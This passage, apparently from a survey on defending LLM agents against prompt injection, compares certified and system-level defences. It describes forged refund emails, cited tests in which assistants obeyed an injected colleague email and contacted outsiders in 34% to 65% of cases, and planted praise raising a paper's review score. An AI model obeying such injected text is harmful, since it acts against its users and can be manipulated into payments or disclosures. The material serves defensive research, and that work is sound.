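A defender can argue that an agent only has to keep damaging actions rare, not block all influence. The theorem allows this for some harmful actions because they have no legitimate counterpart. If the user asked for a summary of the inbox, for example, no genuine email would make it right to wipe the user's files. No legitimate situation that looks the same to the agent calls for that action, so blocking it doesn't make the agent less useful.

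The theorem also counts both errors equally, although they can have very different costs. Suppose a share $r$ of refund emails are forged, paying a forged one loses $L$ euros, and refusing a genuine one costs the user $B$ euros' worth of time. Paying is the better policy when

$$rL < (1-r)B.$$

If 1% of the emails are forged and a refusal costs 5 euros, the assistant should pay refunds below 495 euros and ask the user about larger ones. It will make both kinds of mistake, as the theorem requires, but the expected loss will stay small. Attackers will respond by sending more forgeries. At 10% forged, the threshold falls to 45 euros, so an operator would also need a cap on total payments.

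One of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own tests supports the reply. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the assistant was allowed to do with a request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2. This protection requires the user to approve each external message.

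The reply fails when the costly action is the task itself. If the user wants the assistant to pay a large refund based on one email, a genuine and a forged email can be identical, as in the account-number problem, and any limit restricts both equally. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the email, which a smaller ε doesn't provide.

### Judgment integrity

An attacker can also do harm without causing any unusual action. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives one a higher score because it includes a sentence claiming that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field. Planted product reviews may also lead a shopping agent to buy a worse product. In both cases, the agent makes only the tool calls the user wanted.

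Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity as

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d),$$

where $q$ is the user's request, $d$ is the untrusted text, $J$ is the agent's decision, and $\delta$ is any added text that doesn't change the right answer. They rate six general defences, including CaMeL, and find that none provably enforces this property. CaMeL controls which calls the agent makes and where their arguments come from, not how well the model judges what it reads.

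This definition resembles the unchanged-action certificate, but the attacker's budget depends on relevance instead of a number of documents, so someone has to decide what is relevant. Empty praise is easy to classify, but a false claim that a boiler has a ten-year warranty is harder, because it doesn't change which boiler is best, yet a careful reader with no other source would take it into account. The definition doesn't settle how to treat such a claim. An agent that gives every paper the same score also satisfies the definition, just as an agent that refuses every task is unchanged under attack.

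Bounding rare actions doesn't help here, because accepting a paper is common. If a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, an ε of 1 would let its author raise that to 74%, since the chance of rejection can't fall below 26%. An ε of 0.1 would hold it to 33%, but the limit would apply to the science as well as the flattery, because the author wrote both. At that setting, if a hopeless paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a brilliant one in its place could have at most 5.5%. The shopping agent is easier to protect, because product reviews come from many people and a vote can limit each person's influence.

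### The methods side by side

The table lists the guarantees and losses in usefulness from the earlier sections, along with new results for CaMeL and ARGUS. Losses are in percentage points unless the cell gives another measure.

| Method | What is proved or enforced | Main assumption | Loss when nobody attacks | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among fixed options | The winning option stays the same | At most $k'$ corrupt documents and a lead above $2k'$ | 1 (Llama-2) | One short call per document; 1.63× the time |
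| Vote on payment details | The payment is correct | Honest sources are all right and outnumber corrupt ones | One model declined 4% of payments | One per source |
| RobustRAG, free text | Every reply an attacker could cause is good enough | At most $k'$ planted documents | Up to 7 on short answers with open models; 1 to 15 on biographies, depending on model and settings | One per document; 1.16× to 3.65× the time |
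| ReliabilityRAG | Planted documents probably don't reach the final prompt | At most a fifth are corrupt; contradiction checks rarely fail, and fail independently | 1 or less (GPT-4o-mini) | One per document, plus pairwise checks; 0.61 s against 0.17 s |
| Noisy vote at ε = 1 | One document multiplies any probability by at most 2.7 | Harm is unlikely on clean documents | Wrong choice in 1.2% of 10–0 votes and 6.2% of 8–2 votes | One per document |
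| DP-Fusion | The reply stays close to one written without the marked text | Software marks all untrusted text; plain random sampling | About 60 on questions about the marked text, at budgets up to 0.1 | At least two predictions per token |
| SMSR | Malicious answers win at most 10.4% of the time, with one bad memory in 20 | The judge labels answers correctly; ties never favour the attacker | 5 | Five answers instead of one, each with a judge's label |
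| FIDES | Protected calls don't depend on untrusted text unless the policy allows it | Correct labels and policies | 34 on AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | One per question to the quarantined model |
| CaMeL | Documents can't change the program of calls, though they may steer its branches | Correct labels and policies | 82 on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | One per question to the quarantined model |
| ARGUS | Nothing | – | 5 on AgentLure; 16 on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | Several checks; 1.24× the tokens |

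These losses can't be used to rank the methods, because researchers measured them on different tasks. The losses look small for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which were tested on questions that a single good page can answer and several pages often do. They look large for FIDES and CaMeL, which were tested on tasks where the agent has to act on one file or email. On AgentDojo, where each fact has only one source, Pandey and colleagues' voting system would not act at all, a far larger loss than the 34 points for FIDES.
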